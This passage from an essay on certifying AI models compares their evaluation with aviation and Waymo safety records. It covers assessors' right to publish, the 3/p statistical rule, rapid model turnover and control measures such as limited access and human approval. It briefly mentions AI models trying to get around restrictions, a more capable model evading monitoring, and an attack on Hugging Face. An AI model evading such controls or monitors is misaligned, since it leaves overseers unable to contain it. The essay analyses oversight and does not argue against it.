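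The right to publish matters most, because assessors who cannot stop a release can influence it mainly through what they tell the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, partly to protect trade secrets. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, readers could mistake a question Apollo could not investigate for one it had settled.

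### Open-ended use and frequent new versions

An airline can forbid automatic landings in strong crosswinds, but nobody can list every situation in which people will use a general-purpose model. How well the model writes code in a test is weak evidence of how it will advise someone who is ill. The 3/p rule applies only if the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when people can use the model for almost anything.

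Developers can reply that they don't have to limit what people ask if they limit what the model can do. They can deny it access to the internet, cap its spending or require a person to approve each important action. An organisation can also approve one use at a time, as JPL did when it used Claude to plan a route on Mars. Claude's other abilities, such as writing poetry and tax advice, didn't matter there because JPL wanted only a route and checked it.

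The reply is persuasive when one organisation controls both the model and its surroundings, but weaker for a product that millions of customers connect to their own files and tools. The restrictions also have to hold even if the model tries to get around them. Engineers did not face this problem with automatic trains, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI models can act outside the limits their developers intended.

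Another difficulty is that developers may replace a model within months, so much of the service record belongs to its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, describes a first release to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. OpenAI planned to make the models generally available within weeks. The Trident took ten years to go from its first automatic flare with passengers to approval for landing in thick fog. A few weeks with selected partners can reveal common problems, but not rare ones or those that only hostile users would provoke.

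Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, but a large fleet can help by accumulating miles quickly. Quartz (2026) gives the total in March as over 220 million miles, so the cars covered roughly 50 million in the next three months, or 4 million a week. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the 3/p rule requires about 14 million miles without a serious crash. The fleet could show within four weeks that a new version causes serious crashes no more often than human drivers do. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year, by which time Waymo would probably have changed the software again.

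Operating experience accumulates even faster for a popular language model. If people held 100 million conversations with it every day, a month without a catastrophe would support an upper limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations. But a conversation can contribute to harm that nobody traces back to the model. And heavy use is much better evidence about frequent mistakes than about rare, deliberate attacks, because a month may pass without anyone attempting the most dangerous kind of misuse.

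Some evidence can also carry over from one version to the next. If a developer keeps the same monitoring system, the system's record grows with each model it monitors, and embedded assessors can examine the system as well as the model. The FAA similarly relies on what it knows about a manufacturer's engineers. But a more capable model may evade monitoring that caught its predecessors, so each new version still needs its own tests. Developers could wait for those results before extending a model's access, though they would lose some revenue and perhaps some of their lead over competitors. AI developers still largely decide for themselves how long to wait, whereas British regulators could hold back the Trident until they had the evidence.
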